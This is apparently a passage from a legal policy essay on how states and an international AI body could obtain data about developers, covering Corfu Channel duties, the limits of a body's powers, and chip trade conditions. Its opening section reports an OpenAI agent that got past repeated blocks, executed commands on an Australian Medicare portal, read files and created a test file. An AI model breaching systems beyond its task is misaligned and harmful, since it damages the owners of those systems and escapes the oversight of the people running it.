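On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia), an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent got around repeated blocks to reach non-public parts of a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

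Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent found it could make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

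OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. The company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff saw the email the next day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay in notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts".

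At first, Australia received information it had not asked for. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, Australian officials did not understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later, in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. He had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and the email. He also set up a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

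A separate Senate inquiry asked Altman in writing to appear at a hearing in Canberra, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports. Altman declined to attend the parliamentary committee on AI's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), but OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organisations, and accepted that it should have told them much sooner.

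These were all exchanges between Australian institutions and a company. There is no public sign that Australia asked the United States government for an explanation. It may have raised the matter privately through diplomats, but FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports Albanese's public position that it was up to OpenAI to state why the breaches had occurred.

Australia also looked for a remedy in its own law. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same report says that the June breach broke no current law and that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou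 inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents until the new rules take effect.

The affair is weak evidence of a customary duty on states. Australia claimed that a company should have told it sooner, and the company agreed, but neither said that the United States had a legal duty to supply the information.

### What a request to Washington would have needed

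If Australia had wanted to rely on *Corfu Channel*, its foreign ministry could have sent the US government a diplomatic note setting out the intrusion, the evidence that the agent acted from US territory and the Australian right that the intrusion infringed. In the same note, the ministry could have asked when US authorities learned of the intrusion, what they had done to investigate it and what they had found.

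Much of the evidence was available by late September, because OpenAI had admitted that the model was its own. Australia would still have needed to establish the location. OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, but that does not prove the agent was running on American computers. Australia could have asked OpenAI for the location at the technical briefing, or argued that the researchers who gave the agent its task were working in the United States.

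The US government could not have satisfied Australia's request by replying that it knew nothing. US investigators can require companies to produce records, so the government had ample means of inquiry. Under the Court's approach, it might have had to tell Australia whether it had used them. It could perhaps have satisfied the request by reporting that it had questioned OpenAI and that the company was already giving Australia the technical information.

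A private company's ownership of the agent would not by itself have defeated the request. The Court expected Albania to explain even though it never discovered who laid the mines. But private ownership would have been a serious obstacle to holding the United States responsible for the breach. A company's conduct normally counts as a state's own only in special circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls it. Without such circumstances, Australia would have had to show that the United States knowingly allowed the intrusion or breached a duty to prevent it.

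A court would have little evidence from which to infer that US officials knew of the attack. Albania had lookouts above the channel, whereas an agent's requests to a website pass unnoticed among a vast amount of ordinary traffic. OpenAI says it did not learn of the breach until August. The argument for a duty to warn would be much stronger if US officials had known in June that the agent was attacking Australian systems, but nothing published suggests that they did.

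The nature of the harm is a harder problem, because the Court's passage on explanations concerns an act contrary to international law, and states disagree about whether breaking into a foreign government's computer is one if it causes no damage. France takes a broad view of sovereignty in cyberspace, while Britain has denied that any specific rule prohibits such intrusions beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Both positions deal mainly with what states do to each other, and international law mostly does not bind companies directly, so an intrusion by a company is even harder to classify.

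Australia could have relied on the Court's other phrase, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", and argued that a government has a right to control access to its own servers. The test file would have helped slightly, since the agent changed something on the server as well as reading from it. But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Albania's duty to warn rested on three principles. Two of them, humanity and freedom of navigation, have no obvious application to health statistics, so only the rule against knowingly allowing the use of one's territory remains.

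Australia had a practical reason to go to the company first. OpenAI held the logs, wanted to repair its reputation and provided a technical briefing within two weeks of its email. A US inquiry could still have been useful, because Australia depended heavily on OpenAI's account of its own conduct. In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of earlier failures by its agents. A home state is better placed than a foreign government to resolve the kind of doubt this letter raises, although a letter from one senator is not an inquiry by the United States.

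### What M could learn about Developer D

Suppose that D finishes its training run, and the resulting model breaks into a hospital network in M and shuts it down. M would have a much stronger case than Australia, because the harm would be serious and physical. M could ask N how the model got out, when N's authorities found out and what they had done since. D's earlier safety tests would be relevant if they had shown that the model tended to break into other systems. M would find it harder to justify asking how many chips D had used for training.

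M would have to know about an incident before it could ask for an explanation. A mine explosion is obvious, but an AI agent's breach may go unnoticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Even with a right to an explanation, M would still depend on D or N to tell it about attacks it hadn't detected.

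While D is still planning its run, M cannot rely on the *Corfu Channel* passage to request the chip count, the planned FLOP or the test results, because D has done nothing to M that N could be asked to explain. The body's regular reports, such as a chip register every 90 days, are meant to arrive whether or not there has been an incident. M could ask for them under the duties to prevent harm, if those duties extend to AI, but it could not get them by treating an ordinary training run as an unlawful act.

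## Whether the body may ask, and whether it may write to companies directly

States owe other states the duties to prevent harm and to explain incidents, so M can invoke these duties and the body cannot. The body can still ask questions if its members have given it that power and the way it asks does not infringe N's rights.

### Where the power to ask comes from

An international organisation has only the powers its members give it, whether stated in its founding treaty or implied. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion in *Reparation for Injuries*. After gunmen from a Jewish extremist group killed the UN's mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from the responsible government. The Court held that it could, even though the UN Charter doesn't mention such claims, because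 an organisation also has the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties".

Judge Hackworth, who dissented in part, wanted a stricter test. He thought an organisation could have an implied power only if it needed that power to exercise one its members had expressly granted.

The Court showed in 1996 that an international body's implied powers have limits. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war. The Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was lawful, so the question fell outside the WHO's work. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, which has much broader powers.

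An AI body's request for compute data would pass these tests with little trouble. If its members had told it to track large training runs, it could hardly do so without asking who was planning one. Questions further from that task would be harder to defend. For example, if the treaty covered only the risk of losing control of AI, the body would have no obvious authority to ask D which armed forces use its products.

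MIRI's clause on non-parties removes some of the doubt because it expressly gives the body the power to ask, but only in the rules on challenge inspections. M might argue that the clause doesn't cover a routine annual letter to N, since the drafters gave the power for one situation and could have given it for others. The body could probably still send the letter. A polite question imposes no obligation on anyone, so there is little reason to read the treaty as forbidding it.

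Neither argument would let the body order a test of D's model. The review article in the If Anyone Builds It draft allows the agency to "require evaluations and other tests", but only for models that come from declared training within the treaty's limits, and D has declared nothing. The body could invite D to submit a model, but D would want to know who might see the results. To be honest with D, the body would have to mention in the invitation that the same article lets the agency share detailed information with the parties or the public if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

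If the body exceeded its powers, only its members would have a serious complaint. They could refuse to pay for the work or tell the staff to stop. N would have another reason not to reply, although it could already decline without one.

### Whether N has to recognise the body

N might answer that the body does not exist as far as N is concerned. In *Reparation for Injuries*, the possible claim was against Israel, which had not yet joined the UN. The Court held that the UN was a legal person even in relation to non-members, because fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an organisation with that status.

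A new AI body might have twenty members, or only a handful at first, and N could argue that the Court's reasoning does not extend to a group that small. Many lawyers now think that an organisation with its own organs and tasks is a legal person whether or not outsiders recognise it, but states have acted on the opposite view. The Soviet Union refused to establish official relations with the European Economic Community until 1988, three decades after the Community began work.

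The body's legal personality rarely matters when it is only sending a letter. A charity or a journalist can write to N's foreign ministry whether or not international law recognises them. Legal personality matters when the body wants to do something only a legal person can do, such as make a binding agreement with N, claim compensation from it or sue in its courts. If N signed an agreement with the body to send it D's chip count every year, N could not sensibly keep denying that the body could make agreements.

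Recognition also affects the body's staff. Treaties and national laws usually protect an organisation's officials from lawsuits over their official work. N has not accepted the body's treaty, so it would not have to give the staff any immunity unless it agreed separately.

### How existing bodies ask outsiders

The International Criminal Court faces the same difficulty whenever evidence is in a country that has not joined it. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires parties to cooperate with its investigations, but Article 87(5) allows the Court only to "invite" a non-party to assist, on the basis of an ad hoc arrangement, an agreement or "any other appropriate basis". If the non-party makes an arrangement and then breaks it, the Court may inform its member states, or the Security Council if the Council referred the case. The article provides no consequence for a non-party that declines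 the invitation.

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce recommends that the designers of an AI treaty study the Court's cooperation rules. He argues that even a demanding enforcement system would fail if it could not compel third parties to cooperate. The rules demand a lot of members, and they support part of his case, because an AI treaty would need to say how members must help each other when a developer's staff and data centres are in several countries. They are much less useful for reaching N, because non-members are free to refuse.

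Non-parties' responses have depended largely on whom the Court was investigating. In 2013, the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague. Neither country belonged to the Court, but both allowed his transfer. In 2023, President Biden ordered American agencies to share evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine with the Court. The same year, Russia opened criminal cases against the Court's prosecutor and several judges after they sought and issued a warrant for President Putin. The United States also threatened the Court with sanctions when its investigations involved Americans or Israelis. N might likewise help the body investigate a rival's developer and ignore every question about D.

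In 1961, the General Assembly asked every launching state for information about its space launches, without accusing any of them. The request led to a register, and the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs estimates that states have registered nearly nine in ten of the satellites and other spacecraft ever launched. Most of the recent entries come from states that have joined the Registration Convention, so the figure does not show how well a request works by itself.

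States also chose what to leave out of their reports. In 1963, the United States complained to the UN that the Soviet Union had not reported several planetary probes that had failed in Earth orbit, which it knew about because its own radar had tracked them. A voluntary AI register would have the same weakness, and chip sales data would be a rough substitute for the radar. If N reported 50,000 chips at D's site and M's manufacturers had shipped 200,000 there, the body would at least know to ask about the other 150,000.

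A general call to every government serves the body better diplomatically than a letter about D alone, because N could answer it without appearing to admit that D was dangerous. N would also find it harder to claim that the body was helping D's foreign competitors.

### Whether custom binds a company

The body might prefer to write to D, because D has the data. But customary duties such as preventing harm generally fall on states, so custom generally does not oblige D to answer. If it did, D would owe an answer whatever N thought. International law does punish individuals directly for crimes such as genocide and piracy, but whether a company can breach custom is still disputed. After the Second World War, the tribunals at Nuremberg tried directors of the chemicals group IG Farben, but not the company.

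The Supreme Court of Canada opened the possibility of corporate liability under customary law in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean workers alleged that their government had conscripted them into forced labour at a gold mine partly owned by a Canadian company, Nevsun Resources. They sued Nevsun in British Columbia for breaching customary prohibitions on slavery, forced labour, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity. Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the claims before trial, arguing that customary law did not apply to companies.

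The Court let the customary claims continue by five votes to four. The majority said that custom is automatically part of Canadian law unless legislation conflicts with it, and that it was not "plain and obvious" that companies were exempt. Two of the dissenting judges said that no general practice of holding companies liable existed, and that a rule forbidding certain conduct does not by itself give the victim a right to sue. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether Nevsun had broken customary law.

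Suppose D were Canadian and M sued it for refusing to disclose its chip count. *Nevsun* would help M answer the objection that D is only a company. M would still have to identify a customary rule that requires disclosure, and the evidence does not yet show that states owe such a duty, let alone companies. The workers in *Nevsun* relied on some of the most firmly established prohibitions in international law, and ignoring a questionnaire does not come close to breaching any of them.

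American courts are now much less open to these claims. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over lawsuits by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". From 1980, victims of torture and other abuses used it to sue individuals and eventually companies. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that China used to find and arrest them. They accused the company and its executives of aiding torture, forced labour and other violations.

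In 2004, the Supreme Court left open the possibility of such suits in narrow circumstances. A plaintiff first had to show that the international rule had definite content and wide acceptance. The judge then had to decide whether it was prudent to create a right to sue when Congress had not. In June 2026, however, six of the nine justices held in *Cisco* that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute for breaches of international rules, because this power belongs to Congress and such cases almost inevitably interfere with foreign policy. They also held that a separate law on torture does not cover those who merely help a torturer.

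The majority did not decide whether a company can violate customary law, because the plaintiffs had no right to sue either way. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes a significant litigation risk for companies that has now largely gone. An AI disclosure claim would probably have failed even under the old test, because nobody can point to a widely accepted rule with definite content. After *Cisco*, M could not use the statute even if such a rule emerged, unless Congress passed a law that let it sue.

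### States, officials and private persons

International courts have sometimes had power over private people, and the reasons show what an AI body would lack. The clearest discussion is in the *Blaškić* case at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Tihomir Blaškić was a Bosnian Croat general on trial for crimes against civilians. In January 1997, a judge issued subpoenas for military documents to Croatia and to its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. Croatia refused, arguing that the tribunal could not subpoena a sovereign state.

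The tribunal's appeals judges ruled that October. They distinguished the possible recipients as follows:

| Recipient | What the tribunal could do | What could follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Issue a binding order, but not a subpoena that threatens a penalty | A report to the Security Council |
| An official acting for the state | Nothing directly; it had to address the state | The state answered for the failure |
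| A private person | Issue a subpoena, normally through the national authorities | Contempt proceedings, or prosecution under national law |

Šušak therefore did not have to answer personally. The judges reasoned that an official is an instrument of the state, and only the state can be responsible for what he does in that role. They saw no such obstacle with private people. The tribunal could even contact them directly if national law allowed it or the authorities obstructed its work.

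On this approach, the chief executive of a privately owned developer is a private person, whereas the director of N's AI safety institute is an official. If the body asked the director for D's test results, it would in effect be asking N. The same would apply to staff at a government laboratory when they acted for the state.

The judgment does not give the body power to subpoena anyone. The Yugoslav tribunal's authority over states and individuals came from the Security Council, which created it under Chapter VII. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a later court with Council backing, went further and treated companies as capable of contempt, fining a Lebanese newspaper company 6,000 euros in 2016 for publishing information about confidential witnesses. An AI body that a group of states set up by treaty would have no similar authority over people in N.

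A voluntary letter would be better if it met the conditions the appeals judges set for an order to a state. The order had to identify specific documents, explain briefly why they were relevant, avoid imposing an undue burden and allow enough time. "Please send everything about D's AI programme" would not meet these conditions. "How many AI accelerators will D use for its next training run, and how many FLOP does it plan?" would come much closer, and D would find it harder to claim that answering was impractical.

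### Whether a letter to D infringes N's sovereignty

N may object that the body bypassed it by writing directly to companies. The starting point is the rule in the 1927 *Lotus* judgment that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1980 that international organisations must also follow the general rules of international law, so the body cannot claim greater freedom than its members have.

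An international body does not exercise power over a company by asking it a question it is free to ignore. Foreign governments, academics and investors write to companies every day without telling the company's home state. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs does little to help the home state object, because the rule forbids coercion, and a company that is free to ignore a letter has not been coerced.

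If the body ordered D to reply within thirty days or face a fine, rather than asking, it would be claiming an authority over a company in N that N had never given it. The claim would have no legal effect in N, and N could reasonably protest. Sending inspectors to D's offices without N's permission would be a much clearer violation, even if D's staff welcomed them.

Some letters are more than a question but less than an order. For example, the body might ask for the chip count and add that it will advise members to stop selling chips to developers that do not answer. A state is generally free to decide with whom it trades, so the warning would not automatically make the letter unlawful, but N could no longer dismiss the request as a harmless enquiry.

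The wider treaty could make even a mildly worded letter look threatening. If a body working under MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for attacks on AI facilities, asked D where its largest cluster was, N's defence ministry would want to see the letter, because the answer could help someone plan an attack. The body would do better to ask for the total number of chips and not their locations, at least at first.

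Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who performs a public authority's functions on Swiss soil for a foreign state without permission. It also expressly covers acts for a foreign party or other foreign organisation, so being independent of any single state would not exempt the body. The maximum penalty is normally three years in prison. The rule goes back to a law Switzerland passed in 1935, after Nazi agents kidnapped the exiled journalist Berthold Jacob from Basel.

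Switzerland regards taking evidence as a task for a court, so a foreign lawyer may need permission to question even a willing witness there. In 2021, the country's highest court upheld the conviction of the chairman of an asset management firm who had given client files to the US Justice Department in the hope of avoiding charges against the firm.

If D were Swiss, the body could probably ask D by post for information about D's own chips, provided that D was plainly free to refuse. Sending staff to Zurich to interview D's engineers without the Swiss government's permission would be unwise. Most countries have no rule as broad as Article 271, but the body would have to check N's law before it did more than write. Laws that forbid D to reply are a separate problem.

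The safest practice would be to write to D and send N a copy. N could then object, and D could ask its government for advice. But N might tell D not to answer a request it would otherwise have answered.

### Who already writes to companies

Several international bodies contact companies directly. The UN Security Council appoints panels of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions, and these panels routinely ask banks, shipping firms and manufacturers how goods reached a prohibited buyer. The companies usually have no direct duty to reply, but the panel can publish the fact that they did not.

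That publicity can have a considerable effect. In 2002, a panel on the plunder of natural resources in the Democratic Republic of the Congo listed 85 companies that it considered in breach of the OECD's guidelines for multinational businesses. Many complained that they had been given no fair chance to respond. The Security Council then told the panel to publish the companies' reactions and discuss the findings with them, and the panel later reported that it had resolved many of the cases. An AI body that planned to name developers would need to let them respond before publication.

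The IAEA takes a gentler approach that relies on voluntary participation. After investigators exposed the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan in 2004, the agency started asking manufacturers to report suspicious enquiries for equipment that could help make nuclear weapons. It generally approaches the government first, which then helps it reach the companies. Manufacturers have a reason to help because they do not want to supply a secret weapons programme unknowingly.

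In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and argues that regulating AI needs the active involvement of states. The agency's outreach programme fits his argument and suggests that the body might learn more from chip suppliers in M's territory than from D, because the suppliers' government would support the request. The body would learn the number of chips from them, but not the results of D's safety tests.

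Independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council also write to companies, usually about alleged abuses. One of them, Francesca Albanese, reports on the Palestinian territories. In her July 2025 report, she accused companies from many countries of contributing to human rights violations and international crimes there. She used more than 200 submissions to build a database of about 1,000 companies and other entities. She informed more than 45 of those named in her report of the facts behind her allegations, and 18 replied.

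Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Albanese said she contacted 48 companies, which makes the response rate a little under 40%. By her account, only a few engaged in good faith, and most of those that replied saw nothing wrong with what they had done. This response rate is one of the few available for direct letters from an international expert, but it is a poor forecast for D, because a company accused of complicity in genocide will let its lawyers decide whether to answer, and a request for a chip count would be much less alarming.

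### The sanctions on Francesca Albanese

Her letters also led the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, to impose sanctions on her on 9 July 2025. Rubio (2025), in *Sanctioning Lawfare that Targets U.S. and Israeli Persons*, said the legal ground was that she had "directly engaged" with the International Criminal Court in efforts to prosecute Americans or Israelis without their countries' consent. President Trump had authorised sanctions for such engagement by executive order in February. Rubio added that neither country was a party to the Rome Statute, and called her conduct a "gross infringement" on their sovereignty.

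In his statement, Rubio presented the letters as an escalation. He said that she had sent "threatening letters" to dozens of entities, including major American companies, and had recommended that the Court investigate the companies and their executives. He did not claim that writing to a company was by itself a ground for sanctions, and the executive order contains no such ground. Still, the United States, which objected to the Court's authority over its nationals, cited the letters as part of its case against her.

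According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), Albanese lost access to the banking system as a result, and several European banks refused to open accounts for her. She could not enter the United States, which also kept her from UN headquarters. Georgetown and Columbia universities ended their ties with her. Her husband, an economist at the World Bank, could not travel to its head office, and it suspended him from existing positions.

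The president of the UN Human Rights Council (2025) expressed regret at the decision the next day and called on all UN members to cooperate with its experts. But the UN did not challenge the sanctions in court, and in January 2026 it refused to let Albanese sue in her own name. She needed its permission because she has immunity as a UN expert. Her husband and their daughter, an American citizen, sued instead.

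In May 2026, the district court ordered the government to suspend the sanctions while the case continued. The judge found that Albanese had no power to direct the International Criminal Court and had only offered it an opinion. In his view, the sanctions punished her for speech and probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US Constitution. Foreigners abroad do not normally have that protection, but she had lived in Washington and still owned a home there. JNS's *First Amendment doesn’t protect Albanese’s overseas speech, Trump admin says* reports that the government disputes this on appeal, arguing that she is a foreign citizen who lives and spoke outside the country.

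An appeals court soon paused the order, the government restored the sanctions, and in June the appeals court let them stay in force during the case, according to News' *‘Not acceptable’: UN rights chief slams US sanctions on world body’s rapporteur* (2026). The same report says that the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the measures against Albanese and the Court were contrary to international law.

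On 23 November, a federal judge in New York ruled that the US government may not punish Americans for sharing evidence with the International Criminal Court, Albanese or three Palestinian human rights groups. An earlier order had protected only the two organisations that sued. Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*, describes the November ruling as the first against the sanctions to protect all Americans. The sanctions on Albanese herself remain, however, and the same judge declined to suspend those on three of the Court's judges, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*.

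An AI body would face the greatest danger of sanctions if N were the United States. The existing order concerns the International Criminal Court, so the US government would need a new legal basis to sanction the body's staff. A neutral question about chips would also give it a weaker pretext than an accusation of international crimes. But the Trump administration already rejects international control of AI, and it might not treat a letter about an American developer's safety tests as neutral. A staff member who had never lived in the United States would have a weaker free speech claim than Albanese.

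The body's staff could also face private lawsuits. JNS's *Two Christian charities say United Nations shouldn't be allowed to intervene* reports that two American charities that received Albanese's letters have sued her for defamation in Colorado. The UN says she is immune, and a magistrate judge has recommended letting it join the case to argue this. The UN can rely on a convention on its immunities that the United States has joined. If D sued one of the body's officials in N's courts over a letter, the official would have no such treaty to rely on.

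## Obtaining the data through trade conditions and member states' laws

State N and Developer D can both ignore a letter from the body. Its member states may have more influence, because they control goods that N wants to buy and markets where D wants to sell. If members produce most AI chips, they can refuse to supply countries that provide no data. If D sells its models in a member's market, that member can use its own law to question D. N and D could avoid these demands by giving up the trade, so neither method depends on a customary duty to disclose.

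### How the ozone treaty deals with outsiders

The closest model for a trade condition is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The negotiators worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty, so Article 4 required the parties to restrict trade with those countries. From 1990, each party had to ban imports from non-parties of the main controlled chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1993, it also had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-parties. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing them.

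Article 4(8) allows an exception to these bans. To qualify, a non-party must keep to the same limits on the chemicals as the parties and apply the same restrictions to its own trade with other non-parties. It must also submit the data that Article 7 requires from parties, namely statistics on its production, imports and exports of the chemicals. If a meeting of the parties decides that the country is in full compliance, parties may trade with it as they would with each other, but the article doesn't require them to.

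The parties used this procedure for Colombia in November 1992. Colombia had not joined the protocol, but it had submitted its data. The parties' fourth meeting, in Copenhagen, determined that it was in full compliance (Decision IV/17B). The meeting also made a general offer to other non-parties. According to a summary by the Global Atmosphere Division, a British government office, they would be exempt from the trade controls if they declared full compliance and supplied the data by 31 March 1993. The protocol's ten-member Implementation Committee evaluated figures from non-parties. Colombia needed its exemption for about a year, until it joined in December 1993.

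Colombia had to meet the parties' limits as well as report its figures. N would find the same deal much less attractive for AI, because the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues would rule out the run the body wants to ask about. A milder treaty could offer chips in return for data alone. N would be more likely to accept that, but D could then use members' chips for a run that members do not allow at home.

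The Copenhagen meeting also used trade conditions to push existing parties to accept later changes to the treaty. In 1990, the parties had agreed to control more chemicals. According to the Global Atmosphere Division's summary, a party that did not ratify that change or supply the relevant data by a 1993 deadline would count as a non-party for the added chemicals. An AI treaty could treat a new FLOP threshold the same way, so that a member that rejected the threshold could not keep buying chips on a member's terms.

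Every UN member has since joined the protocol. The trade rules probably helped, but so did a fund that paid poorer countries to switch and the substitutes that manufacturers developed for the chemicals. An AI treaty with twenty parties would put less pressure on N, especially if N could buy chips from another country that had stayed out.

### Wildlife permits and tuna catches

The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, known as CITES, requires much less of non-parties. Its parties need permits to trade in protected animals and plants. Under Article X, a party may accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party's authorities if it substantially conforms to the convention's requirements. The parties later agreed that the document should, among other things, certify that the export will not harm the species' survival. They also agreed to check the issuing authority against a list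 the convention's secretariat keeps.

For AI chips, the equivalent would be a certificate from N for each shipment, naming the buyer, the site and the intended use. N would not have to accept any limit on D's training. The body would learn about the chips M exported to D, but not about those D already owned or bought elsewhere. It would also have to trust the official who signed the certificate, and a government that badly wants D to succeed may not check D's claims carefully.

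The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, which regulates tuna fishing, grants some non-members a formal "cooperating" status. Under criteria its members adopted in 2003, an applicant must supply data on its past catches and its fleet, and then report the same data as members do. It must also promise to respect the conservation rules and explain how it makes its boats comply. The members review the status every year, so a non-member that stops reporting can lose it. Taiwan has taken part on this basis as a "fishing entity", a term that avoids the question of whether it is a state. A similar status could suit Taiwan under an AI treaty.

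The tuna commission also gathers data on countries that do not cooperate. In 1992, its members agreed to require a document with every import of bluefin tuna, giving details such as the boat's flag, the area of the catch and the weight. Importing countries sent the figures to the commission, and members could use them to identify fleets that ignored the rules. In 1996, the members agreed to ban bluefin imports from Belize, Honduras and Panama. Panama joined two years later, and the members then lifted the ban on its bluefin. Members of an AI treaty could likewise send records of their chip exports to the international body. Those records would show how many chips N had bought from them, even if N never replied to a letter.

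### Chips in exchange for data

Besides withholding AI chips from outsiders, Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries for meeting standards on AI oversight. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries chips.

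Without an exception, N must either join the AI treaty or go without chips. An exception like the one in the ozone treaty would also let N buy chips if it provides data. Article 36 of the Vienna Convention allows this arrangement.

Suppose the members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that Taiwan follows the same export rules. Together they would control most steps in making the best AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory. The members could ask for different data depending on what N or D wanted from them.

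| What N or D wants | Data the members could ask for | How D or N could avoid the condition |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Number, location and owner of all D's chips, with regular updates | Use chips D already has, or smuggle them |
| Machines and memory for N's own chip factories | The factories' output and their customers | Develop replacements, which may take years |
| Rented computing power in M | Planned FLOP and duration of each run | Train in N |
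| Customers in M | Safety tests and incidents for models on sale there | Stop selling in M |

Suppose D wants to order 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so at that price the order would cost roughly $3 billion. N could secure the order by reporting the number of chips at D's sites, which D already knows. The planned FLOP is more sensitive because competitors could use it to guess D's plans, so N would probably want the body to keep it secret. Members could later get the new model's test results by making D's next order conditional on them.

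A refusal by N would also hurt the members, because their own companies would lose the $3 billion sale. A government under pressure from its chip industry might then start granting exceptions. Once one large supplier country did so, N would have little reason to keep negotiating with the other members.

The offer does not affect chips D already owns. If D had 100,000 H100s when the treaty entered into force, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five months without buying anything from the members. D would have a strong reason to stockpile chips while governments were still negotiating, so members that wanted the condition to work might have to restrict sales before the treaty took effect.

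The offer is also worth less if N makes its own chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, have developed alternatives. In 2025, according to press reports, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government trying to build up its own suppliers may see little value in access to foreign chips.

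N would give up less information for imported chips if it could make its own. How much less would depend on how good its chips were and how many it could make. If N's chips were a third as fast as imported ones, D would need three times as many, or three times as long, for the same run, so imported chips would still be useful to D. Members could also withhold the machines and memory that N's factories need, but that might persuade N to replace those as well.

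If N were the United States, the remaining members would have very little leverage. In theory, the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines from American companies, and Taiwan could withhold chip manufacturing. But ASML's machines contain American components, and Taiwan relies on American support for its defence. Both governments seem very unlikely to impose such restrictions to find out how many chips an American developer owns.

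### The objection from trade law

N might complain that the condition breaks the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which most countries belong. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally requires WTO members to treat each other equally and forbids most bans on exports. If M sold chips to parties to the AI treaty but refused to sell them to N, it would seem to break both rules.

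M would then have to rely on an exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. It could not apply such a measure in a way that discriminated arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same position. The WTO's Appellate Body explained this limit in a dispute over an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. In 1998, it accepted that the ban served a legitimate conservation aim under a related exception, but ruled against the United States because it had in effect required every exporting country to adopt the American turtle programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that were about as effective, and tried to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. The Appellate Body upheld the revised policy in 2001.

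A clause like Article 4(8) would help M's defence, because N could obtain chips by meeting the same conditions as a party. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators consulted a GATT lawyer about their own trade rules, and no government has challenged those rules at the WTO. M's case would still be harder to prove, because the scientific evidence against CFCs was already strong, whereas M would have to show that withholding chips was necessary to protect human life when experts disagree about the danger.

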